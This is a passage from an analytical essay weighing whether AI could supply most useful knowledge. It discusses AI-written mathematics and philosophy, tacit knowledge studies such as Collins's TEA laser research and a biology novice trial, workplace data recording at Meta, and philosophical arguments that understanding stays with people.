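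Some mathematicians may not want to spend their careers this way. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would slow down the people who might otherwise learn from the company's proofs, but it wouldn't stop the company from producing them.

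The premise is therefore plausible for detailed mathematical proofs, and may already be true of them. It is much less plausible for all useful knowledge. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, and their slow trials and experiments give people time to catch up. Turning a discovery into a working invention adds further delay.

### Claude's article in a philosophy journal

Philosophy also lacks a proof checker like Lean, and Stenseke's forecast depends on whether AI can make progress in philosophy. In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article by the philosopher Simon Goldstein for which Claude wrote all the text. Svensson (2026) describes how this happened in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"). The journal knew that Claude had written the text, the article names Claude as part of its method, and Goldstein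 attached a report on how they had worked together. Claude isn't listed as a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be authors.

Goldstein compared his role to that of a strict supervisor directing a doctoral student. He wrote that he aims to discover important new truths, and that he believes using AI well helps people discover more of them. His August post explaining this on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, drew more than 340 comments. Some readers agreed that philosophers should use AI if it helps them find the truth. Others were furious, and talked of resigning and moving to the woods to write slowly with pen and paper. Many complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsily written. Svensson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, replied that this problem was not new in philosophy.

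She replies similarly to the objection that AI only rephrases old ideas, arguing that few philosophers can honestly claim to have had a completely new idea and that much of their work consists of interpretation, analysis and overviews. This is a fair defence of Claude's article as philosophy, but it gives less support to the third premise, which requires results that people didn't already have. A paper that mostly reorganises known arguments makes them easier to use but adds little to AI's exclusive share.

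The article shows that text written by a model under close supervision can meet the standards of an established journal. But it is a single case, and Goldstein chose the project and directed the work, as OpenAI's staff did with Navier–Stokes. A better measure would be the share of such articles that journals accept when the editors don't know who wrote them. It would also help to know whether other philosophers use the arguments five years later.

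### Why a share of text is not a share of knowledge

Goldstein's readers knew that a model had written the article, but for most new text, people have to guess. They can train a program on examples of human and AI writing and use it to classify new pages, but it can misclassify formal human writing as AI writing. They can also look for words that suddenly became more common after chatbots spread, and calculate how much AI writing would explain the increase. This second method works better for a large collection than for any single page.

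Neither method shows who made a discovery. A biologist might spend three years on an experiment and then ask a model to write up the results. A word count would attribute that paper to AI, although people produced all of the new knowledge. If a model finds a proof and a mathematician rewrites it from scratch, the text would count as human even though AI made the discovery.

The amount of text AI systems produce can also be far out of proportion to the amount of knowledge. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 50 working lifetimes to finish them. The result was one theorem, and most of the text presumably consisted of failed attempts, repetition and messages between agents.

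Huang's 90 per cent is a long way off, even measured by number of papers. The October manuscripts amounted to less than a tenth of one per cent of the articles that journals publish in a year. If people kept writing a million articles a year, AI would need to produce about 34 releases the size of October's every day to reach 90 per cent.

If only the most important results are counted, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis would surely be near the top of the list for mathematics in autumn 2026, and AI supplied much of the work for both. By that measure, Huang's figure no longer looks absurd for mathematics. But mathematics is a small part of useful knowledge. If it made up 5 per cent of the value of everything people and AI discover in a year, and AI produced all of it, AI would still have to produce more than 89 per cent of the new knowledge in all other fields taken together to reach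 90 per cent overall.

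## Field studies and trials of unwritten knowledge

Mathematicians write down a great deal of what they know, because nobody accepts a theorem until its proof is written, but people at a paper mill or a hospital may never write down much of theirs. Testing the premise that most useful knowledge is on record, or could be, therefore requires evidence from people who have tried to learn practical work from records alone.

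### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. They can also ride a bicycle without knowing the rule they follow, which Polanyi had worked out in an earlier book. A cyclist who starts to fall steers in the direction of the fall, and the curve that corrects a given lean widens with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

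Polanyi also argued more generally that all explicit knowledge depends on some tacit knowledge. Anyone who reads an instruction has to know how to apply it. A second instruction could explain how to apply the first, but the reader would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. At some point the reader must be able to apply an instruction without being told how.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins (1974) made a similar point about algebra. A pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week, but can stand for a different number in the next problem. Collins thought that a list of such rules would grow until it resembled a list of every past use of x, and that such a list could not guide future use.

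Language models have made that last step doubtful. They learn from, in effect, a very long list of past uses, and they use x correctly in new problems. Other programs learn to recognise faces from photographs without anyone telling them how. Polanyi and Collins may well be right that people can't state everything they know, but the premise requires only that the record contain enough examples of people using that knowledge.

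### Unstated, bodily and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge according to what keeps it from being explicit. People could put some of it into words but haven't, because it is secret, because nobody asked or because they don't realise it matters.

Other tacit knowledge is physical, such as a cyclist's ability to balance. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans call this somatic tacit knowledge, and they include in it the skill scientists need to build and handle their equipment.

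In a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates collective tacit knowledge in society itself and describes individuals as parasites that feed on it. A cyclist needs bodily knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to judge whether a driver at a junction will give way.

The operator at the paper mill probably uses all three. Her ability to hear a failing bearing is bodily. If she always listens just after the machine has warmed up, that is an unstated habit she could describe to a new colleague. She and her colleagues have settled over the years how bad a noise has to be before anyone stops the machine.

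### Seven laboratories and a laser

In a 1974 study, Collins traced how a technique spread between laboratories. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure, because electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

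Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Many attempts failed even after a visit, and led to more visits and calls. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

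The written sources were inadequate partly because some scientists were protecting a lead. One at the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. One laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought unimportant, and a Canadian scientist noticed it only because of his previous experience.

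Some of the information that did get through called for more precision than was needed. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Taber's summary gives this sort of laboratory craft as an example of collective knowledge. The transformer and the banister rail seem to fit the unstated kind better, since one sentence would have conveyed either. In other cases the knowledge didn't exist yet. One of the laser's developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up.

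Collins admitted that his field probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was so new that scientists had learned little of the craft in their training. He also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without any contact. Two or three firms were already selling versions of the laser, and the written record was improving, with a recent article giving scale drawings and even part numbers. An American team following the article still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

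Sometimes unwritten knowledge takes much longer to enter the record. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories did not repeat until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. Distrust may explain some of the rest. According to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), researchers elsewhere thought the precision the Russians claimed was impossible, and people are less likely to persevere with a measurement if they doubt that anyone has made it.

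### Visitors to Ford and Toyota

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, gives two examples of unwritten knowledge at the scale of whole factories. They come from a March 2026 essay published in Arab News as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* Delegations from Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere visited Henry Ford's factories to see how they made the Model T. Frey argues that no blueprint contained the crucial know-how, which lay in the order of the work, the tooling, and how people on the shop floor solved day-to-day problems. He writes that Toyota's production method was also hard to copy, because it depended on people's routines and culture.

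The visitors must have thought the journey worthwhile, but that doesn't show that what they learned was impossible to record. No one compared them with engineers who stayed at home and studied films of the assembly line. A film could have captured much of what a delegation saw at Ford, including the tools and the order of the work. Toyota is probably better evidence for Frey's view. If the important part was how workers and managers treated each other when something went wrong, a film of the line running smoothly would have missed it.

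Frey adds that industries would cluster less in Silicon Valley or the City of London if knowledge moved easily. Clustering is weaker evidence, because companies also cluster to be near investors and to hire each other's staff.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help people acquire practical skills. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they couldn't contact anyone for help, so their position was much like that of Collins's physicists before they made any phone calls.

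Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence. Nine successes are too few to tell whether models help or hinder. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with models divided by the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without models, anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent could plausibly succeed with them.

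Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the sequence, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results were slightly better for the models. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, although the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. People with models also reached almost every intermediate step at a higher rate than people without them. But between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

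The group without AI may be the more interesting one for the premise about records. Experts had expected novices to struggle with cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy as they multiply, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded, compared with 69 per cent of those who also had models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. So more than half of the beginners without AI learned a supposedly tacit skill from recordings, with no mentor. The physicists of 1971 had only text and diagrams, which may be one reason they did worse.

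Some of the models' failures involved explicit rather than tacit knowledge. In one task that called for exact technical analysis, they frequently gave wrong answers. The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with models never sent one a picture, so it had only a beginner's description of what was on the bench. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a model that could watch through a camera might do better still, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of either.

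### Knowledge that models picked up from text

The best evidence that AI can absorb unstated know-how comes from a call centre. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant had been trained on past support conversations and data on which ones had gone well. It followed each new conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore.

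Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and weaker agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Novices' messages became more like those of the best agents, and people who had used the assistant for some time kept part of their improvement when it broke down. The model had learned the best agents' habits from what they typed, without anyone asking them to write a manual, and novices picked up those habits by using it.

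This was a favourable case because support agents do nearly all their work in text and the company could see whether each problem had been solved. By contrast, a model trained on everything the paper mill's operator typed would learn very little about bearings.

Common sense is a much larger body of unwritten knowledge. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language. They entered statements such as "every tree is a plant" and "plants die eventually", from which a program could work out that trees die. After decades they had entered millions of statements, but there was always more that nobody had thought to include.

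Language models learned much of this knowledge without anyone listing it. Few people write that rain makes you wet if you have no umbrella, but people do write stories in which someone forgets an umbrella and arrives soaked. A model gets better at predicting "soaked" if its parameters reflect the connection. Cyc's staff had to notice each piece of common sense before they could write it down, whereas a model can learn it from text whose writers took it for granted.

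Text leaves out some of what people take for granted. People use menus all day, for example, but almost never describe how they do it. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that Meta found in 2026 that its models were good at coding and research but still struggled with drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts.

### Hayek's man on the spot

Dispersed knowledge is mostly easy to put into words, but it may stay out of the record because it is useful only briefly and only to someone who can act on it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) gave the examples of an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. He thought such facts were as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques, although people tended to look down on them.

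Hayek argued that central planners would have to work from statistics, which statisticians produce by lumping together items that differ in place and quality. The differences they ignore may be what matters for a particular decision, so he concluded that planners had to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices supply this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine. An economy can therefore use knowledge that no single person or machine has gathered.

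In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a lot of economically valuable knowledge is in people's heads and private databases, outside any public training set, and that more computing power can't make up for its absence. He therefore expected rocket companies to make the best AI for designing rockets, and no single system to be best at everything. He may be right, but that doesn't keep AI's coverage share low, because if every company ran a good model on its own data, AI systems together could cover most of what was in those databases.

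Hayek's point about statistics has also weakened since 1945. A computer can record each bearing in a warehouse instead of lumping them together, and a model with access to the records can look up today's stock. Facts that nobody has entered are still difficult to get, such as the driver's plan to pass the mill on Thursday. Hayek observed that others can use what a person knows only by letting that person decide or by getting their active cooperation. The shipper in his example had a good reason not to cooperate, since he would lose his living if everyone knew which ships had room.

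### Recording people at work

*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes thousands of employers that track where their staff are, how fast they work and what they write to each other. Most of this data captures little know-how. One clinic tracked the length of a pharmacist's appointments, and her managers told her to spend less time with patients. The length of an appointment doesn't show what she noticed about the patient or why the appointment ran long.

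Meta tried something closer to recording skill. In April 2026, it told its US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work programs and take occasional screenshots. A spokesperson said models that help people use computers "need real examples of how people actually use them", according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes*.

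Meta's employees couldn't opt out of the recording at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration papers, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In June, Meta responded with a button that paused the recording for up to 30 minutes. Later that month, an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. It has said taking part will be optional if the programme returns, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

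It isn't clear whether any model has learned anything from the recordings, and Meta has published no results. NDTV reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used them to train its latest models, while its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff the same month that the data had been more useful than expected.

Other developers are buying records that already exist. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports six-figure offers to companies for their archives, sometimes with only 48 hours to decide. After Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, Google offered $10 million for its internal data, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The newsletter *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* reports that the data company Micro1 later bid $12.5 million (about two cents per email or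 chat message) and plans to spend $1 billion on company data within a year.

The Spirit archive would be nearly useless for Hayek's purposes, since it no longer matters which flight was short of crew one morning in March. But it may contain thousands of examples of how experienced staff found a replacement crew, and another airline could use those.

### The law and unwilling workers

Frey anticipates the reply that companies could record the missing know-how by putting cameras, microphones and sensors everywhere. He answers that recording everything would conflict with the European Union's data protection law, and that the Union's AI Act doesn't allow such surveillance without restriction either. The plan also assumes that people will share what they know while being monitored. Even without these obstacles, he doubts that all know-how, let alone judgement, would be so easy to digitise.

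The legal obstacle is serious in Europe. Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026) reports that Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity, and that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. It also cites Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, who thinks a programme like Meta's would probably break European data protection law. American employers generally only have to tell their staff they are being monitored, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees' keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*.

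This difference matters less for skills that are the same everywhere. A model that learned to use a spreadsheet from recordings made in Texas could use one in Milan, so European law would delay the recording of such a skill only if every other country had similar rules. European law protects local knowledge much better, because recordings from Texas would not show how a mill in Lombardy keeps its 60-year-old machine running.

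Unwilling workers are also a weaker obstacle than Frey suggests, at least for office work. Many Meta employees signed the petition, but the company stopped recording only after the leak. Employees may never find out that a company has sold their messages. In Spirit's case, more than 120 members of the US Congress urged both companies to protect former employees' privacy, and Google said an independent firm would remove or disguise any personal information.

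Such protections make the knowledge harder to obtain. Hayek counted knowledge of people among the most valuable kinds, and an archive without names may no longer show whom the staff called when a particular engine wouldn't start. People who know their employer sells their messages can also move their more candid conversations elsewhere. The laser builders held back a good deal while answering every question truthfully.

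### What recording could capture

Nobody has measured how much useful knowledge is unrecorded, so no figure supports the word "most" in the premise. It is more plausible that most useful knowledge could be recorded than that it already has been, but how plausible depends on the kind of knowledge.

Recording works best for knowledge that is merely unstated, as the call centre showed. Even then, the recordings have to include failures as well as successes. Film of one working laser would have shown the transformer but not that it mattered. A program that compared records of 50 lasers with different transformers, including which ones worked, might have found that it did.

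Capturing bodily knowledge requires cameras, microphones and force sensors, since a keystroke log contains almost none of it. It also requires many examples. If two bearings a year fail at the operator's mill, recording 100 failures there would take 50 years. If 500 similar mills pooled their recordings, it would take about five weeks. The resulting program might detect a bad bearing from vibrations that the operator can't hear, which would still count towards AI's coverage. Manual skills also require suitable machines, because film of a mechanic fitting a part is of little use to an AI system that has no machine capable of fitting it.

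Collective knowledge is the hardest to judge. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021) quotes Collins as saying that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate bits of information. Language models have since learned languages, including many of the conventions that go with them, from what people wrote to each other, so his comparison now seems a weaker reason to think that machines couldn't learn such knowledge. Whether they understand what they have learned is a separate philosophical question.

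A community's standards also keep changing. After an accident, the mill's staff might start to stop the machine for noises they would have ignored the year before, perhaps without anyone announcing a new rule. A model trained on the old recordings would give outdated advice until it received new ones. To keep up, it would need continual recording of people at work, which Meta's employees petitioned against.

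## Philosophical arguments that understanding stays with people

Some philosophers think a model could process every recording of a mill's staff at work and still understand none of it. If they are right, part of what people know will stay with people no matter how much of their work a company records. But an argument for this view falls short if it shows only that AI understands in a different way, or if it identifies something that AI lacks but that people don't need in order to explain, predict, make or decide things.

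### Tranvik against Stenseke

The Swedish exchange of October 2026 contains several of these arguments in rough form. It began when Svensson asked, about the AI-written philosophy article, whether philosophers might have a duty to use AI if they are after truth and it helps them reach it, or whether AI hollows out a kind of research that consists of human thinking. Stenseke answered on 13 October that the situation was more dramatic, because philosophers would have to ask what remained of their research once AI did it better. He then set out his three stages.

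Tranvik replied ten days later that the future follows no law. He argued that three-period schemes belong to the study of the past, as when archaeologists speak of the stone, bronze and iron ages. In his view, Stenseke had applied such a scheme to events that hadn't happened, and so had assumed how his transition period would end. Tranvik's rival scheme covered the past four years, in which people first played with chatbots, then handed over more and more of their thinking, and have now largely capitulated, accepting what AI produces without criticism. As an example of the harm, he gave the explosive growth of citations to works that don't exist in research, including philosophy. He also cited the historian Françoise Waquet, who has shown how far scientific work depends on emotions and relationships between people. He concluded that people could and should resist.

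In his final reply, Stenseke pointed out that people err too, so by Tranvik's standard we should hesitate to let people deal with knowledge at all. He called Tranvik's point about hallucination a textbook case of "AI can do X, but never Y", a kind of claim that has repeatedly proved wrong. If AI can teach people how life began or how to reduce suffering, he thought refusing would be hostile to humanity. He also complained that Tranvik had rejected the future he described without proposing another.

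The charge of determinism is about half right. Stenseke made his scenario conditional, asking what awaits us *if* no lasting Y turns up, and he mentioned slowing or regulating AI to avert a catastrophe. But he treated "people give up research" as if it followed from "AI is better at philosophy", when it also depends on what universities, journals and readers decide.

The record of failed predictions weakens Tranvik's argument less than Stenseke believes. Every failed prediction on Stenseke's list concerns a performance, such as winning at Go. Tranvik's main claim is about who carries and shares knowledge, so no performance could refute it. But for the same reason, the claim doesn't help a mill manager decide whether to trust an AI on bearings.

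Stenseke's argument about harm works well for his examples, because a treatment that reduces suffering does so whoever discovered it. But Tranvik could accept the treatment and still object to what automation does to researchers. He didn't say which uses of AI he would refuse, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree in practice.

### Plausible text without beliefs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more detailed version of Tranvik's complaint about indifference to truth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

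1. To know something is to hold a belief that one can test and revise.
2. A language model only continues text in likely ways, and nothing inside it forms, tests or revises a belief.
3. So a language model knows nothing, even when its answers are right.

They describe a model's output as a random walk in which each token is a point and the model's probabilities determine the next one. On this view, a true sentence and a false one are both just paths. They also list seven "fault lines" between people and models. People start from their senses, interpret situations rather than splitting up strings of characters, remember what happened to them, have motives, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure and care about the consequences. A model given only a transcript, for example, may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark.

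The random walk description is accurate but proves little. A chess game is also a path through a set of positions, and a statistician could assign a probability to each of a grandmaster's moves without showing that she had no plan. The argument depends on how the probabilities arise. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier learned to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside a model, which is evidence that models carry some internal trace of the difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that when a model writes "I'm not sure", this is only more text and reflects no inner signal. But if a model writes it mostly when it would otherwise be wrong, the mill can use the warning whether or not it reflects an inner signal.

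The argument that understanding stays with people is stronger when it concerns revision. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so one user's correction doesn't reach the next user unless the developer stores it. Within a single task, however, a system can propose a proof, run the proof checker Lean, read the error and try again. Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe that adding tools makes a system more convincing but not more knowledgeable. That seems wrong for a proof that Lean has accepted, since Lean checks the proof's logic, however fluent the system is. AI systems appear to test and revise claims in their own way, which works well in some fields and badly in others.

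Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't show that AI fails to supply useful knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear a condition they call "Epistemia", in which people feel they know something because an answer sounds right, without having judged it. They stress that this condition doesn't depend on error rates, so the worry about users would remain even if every answer were true.

### A body and something to lose

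The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people see what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in the world. He thought no list of facts and rules could replace this. Vallor (2024) emphasizes feeling in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She writes that today's systems feel no pain, joy, fear or love and have no sense of their place in the world. She once asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster.

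Together, their views suggest this argument:

1. To understand a situation is to grasp what matters in it.
2. Things matter only to a being that can feel and has something to lose.
3. AI systems feel nothing and have nothing to lose.
4. So they understand no situation.

Cyc's difficulties support Dreyfus's argument about lists of rules. Language models weaken the wider argument, because they learned a good deal of common sense from text without having a body. Having a body is also different from having a stake in what happens to it, since a robot can damage itself in a fall and presumably not mind. The third premise is plausible for present systems but unproven, because there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine. If it is true, AI has no feeling at all, rather than a different kind of feeling.

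The step from the argument's first premise to its second is weak. A midwife who has never given birth can know what matters to a woman in labour, so understanding what matters to someone doesn't require having the same thing at stake. The midwife has felt other pains, and a machine may have felt none. But a program that monitors the sound of a mill's bearings can give a useful warning without caring whether the mill stops, as long as someone has specified that stops are expensive.

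Having something to lose probably helps most in situations the instructions don't cover. An operator who works beside the rollers has good reason to investigate a smell that no checklist mentions. That motive is valuable, but developers can also train a system to investigate whatever looks unusual. Vallor's point is stronger as a criticism of the word "superhuman" than as an argument for a limit on what AI can supply.

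### Proofs that nobody understands

In 1993 the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn urged their colleagues to separate speculation from rigorous proof. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, replied that mathematicians succeed if they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, not if they fill a quota of theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right.

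He illustrated what he meant by understanding with the derivative, a basic idea in calculus. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. A formal definition covers all of these, but a student who has only the definition lacks most of what a mathematician uses. Thurston's position leads to the following argument:

1. Mathematics advances only when people understand more of it.
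2. A computer can confirm a proof that nobody understands.
3. So such a proof does not, by itself, advance mathematics.

The second premise is now hard to deny. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, writes that for three centuries, apart from a few disputed cases, mathematicians understood whatever they certified. He contrasts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the related work of Alpöge and Buckmaster, who also used AI. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explains that people gained understanding as a by-product of checking proofs when the only way to check one was to read it, whereas a program like Lean checks proofs without producing any understanding.

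Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, defend something close to the first premise. They reject the "Standard View", on which an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because someone could turn it into a formal proof. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to fit the proofs mathematicians already accepted, so formal correctness can't be what made those proofs valuable. They add that some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable. They also cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can rule on any mathematical statement. Rav believed such an oracle would end mathematics, because new concepts come out of the search for proofs.

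The two camps may be closer than this suggests. Avigad (2026), one of the Standard View's most prominent defenders, agrees in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Jaffe and Quinn had used Thurston's own work as an example of speculation, so he was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn objected in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from whether readers can rely on what mathematicians publish. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, compare him with equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe mathematics very differently.

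Thurston's argument can't show that AI lacks understanding, because he defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", a definition he admitted sounded almost circular. Under this definition, a machine would not count as a mathematician however deeply it understood a proof.

Gamburd describes a test, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, that bears on whether an AI understands mathematics. An examiner gives an AI prover a famous conjecture by Ramanujan, but no outside data or theory, and asks whether it is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because the known proof relies on whole theories that people developed first. If it succeeded by developing theories of its own, it would be hard to deny that it had some understanding. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) gives some evidence that AI already goes about proofs differently.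 It compares the earlier results cited in AI proofs with those cited in Heath's proofs, and finds that the AI proofs have a distinctive style. That style might equally reflect a different kind of understanding or no understanding at all.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as mathematicians can now do with the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding is useful mainly for solving the next problem. AI may need people less than Thurston supposed for that too, since OpenAI's agents applied the solution of a simpler fluid problem to the harder one.

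People are still needed to decide whether a formal statement is the one they meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If an AI wrongly allowed zero, it could use 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to obtain a formally certified proof that Fermat was wrong. To catch the mistake, someone has to know that the theorem was meant to exclude zero.

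### What people know about themselves

Knowing what one meant is an example of first-person knowledge, which people have of their own experiences and aims. It is the basis of another argument:

1. People know some of their own feelings, wishes and plans without consulting any evidence.
2. Anyone else, including an AI, has to infer these from what they say and do.
3. Many useful decisions depend on them.
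4. So some useful knowledge starts with people and can reach AI only through them.

This argument makes much weaker philosophical assumptions than the others, since it doesn't depend on whether a machine could be conscious. Even a conscious machine that knew its own pain would have to ask a patient about theirs. The third premise is also easy to accept, because a doctor can't choose well between a treatment that prolongs life and one that relieves pain without learning which the patient wants more.

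But the conclusion gives people exclusive knowledge only until they share it. Once the patient has described the pain, the AI has the information too. People also misjudge themselves. Someone who sincerely reports sleeping badly may have slept for seven hours, and a watch that records movement could provide a more accurate record.

Aims are harder for AI to obtain, because people often haven't settled them yet. If the mill's owner is torn between modernising the machine and selling the site, there is no fact about her choice for an AI to discover. It may predict what she will do, perhaps more accurately than she can, but she still has to decide. Knowledge of people's aims may be a tiny fraction of all useful knowledge, but much of the rest is useless until someone decides what it is for.

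### Kempes and Krakauer's visitor

The scientists Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer believe that people will have plenty to do even if AI surpasses them, and that there might be more interesting work than before. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they imagine an alien landing on Earth with answers to everything scientists hope to discover. Scientists would first have to learn to communicate with it. They would then have to learn what it knew, which might take generations, and debate the meaning of whatever didn't overlap with their own knowledge.

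Kempes and Krakauer argue that people who expect AI to replace scientists see science only as a source of useful solutions, when it is often a search for understanding. They compare it with activities that survived the arrival of better machines. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet more people play chess now than ever, and grandmasters use chess programs as coaches. A sports car would finish a marathon in about a tenth of the winner's time, but nobody thinks this makes the race pointless. Cheap quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry, but it recovered by making increasingly intricate mechanical watches.

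The best reply draws on these same examples. Stenseke also uses chess, but as an example of a pastime that people still enjoy. Spectators care who runs a marathon, but someone who simply has to travel 26 miles will take a car, and a hospital that needs a cancer drug is like that traveller. Mechanical watches survived because some buyers wanted craftsmanship, while most people who wanted the time bought something else. If science goes the same way, scientists may have as much work as they like without being needed for new results, and they may not be paid for it. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funding bodies will be tempted to conclude that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension.

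The story of the alien visitor is a stronger argument than the example of the chess players, because nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. But the scientists in the story are pupils, and they would have less to do if the visitor taught well. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, give a reason to keep training people anyway. They argue that each generation should look after human mathematical traditions for the next, whether or not mathematics still needs people to progress. If learning from the visitor took generations, a single generation that stopped training students could end the effort.

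### Accepting an answer without the reasons

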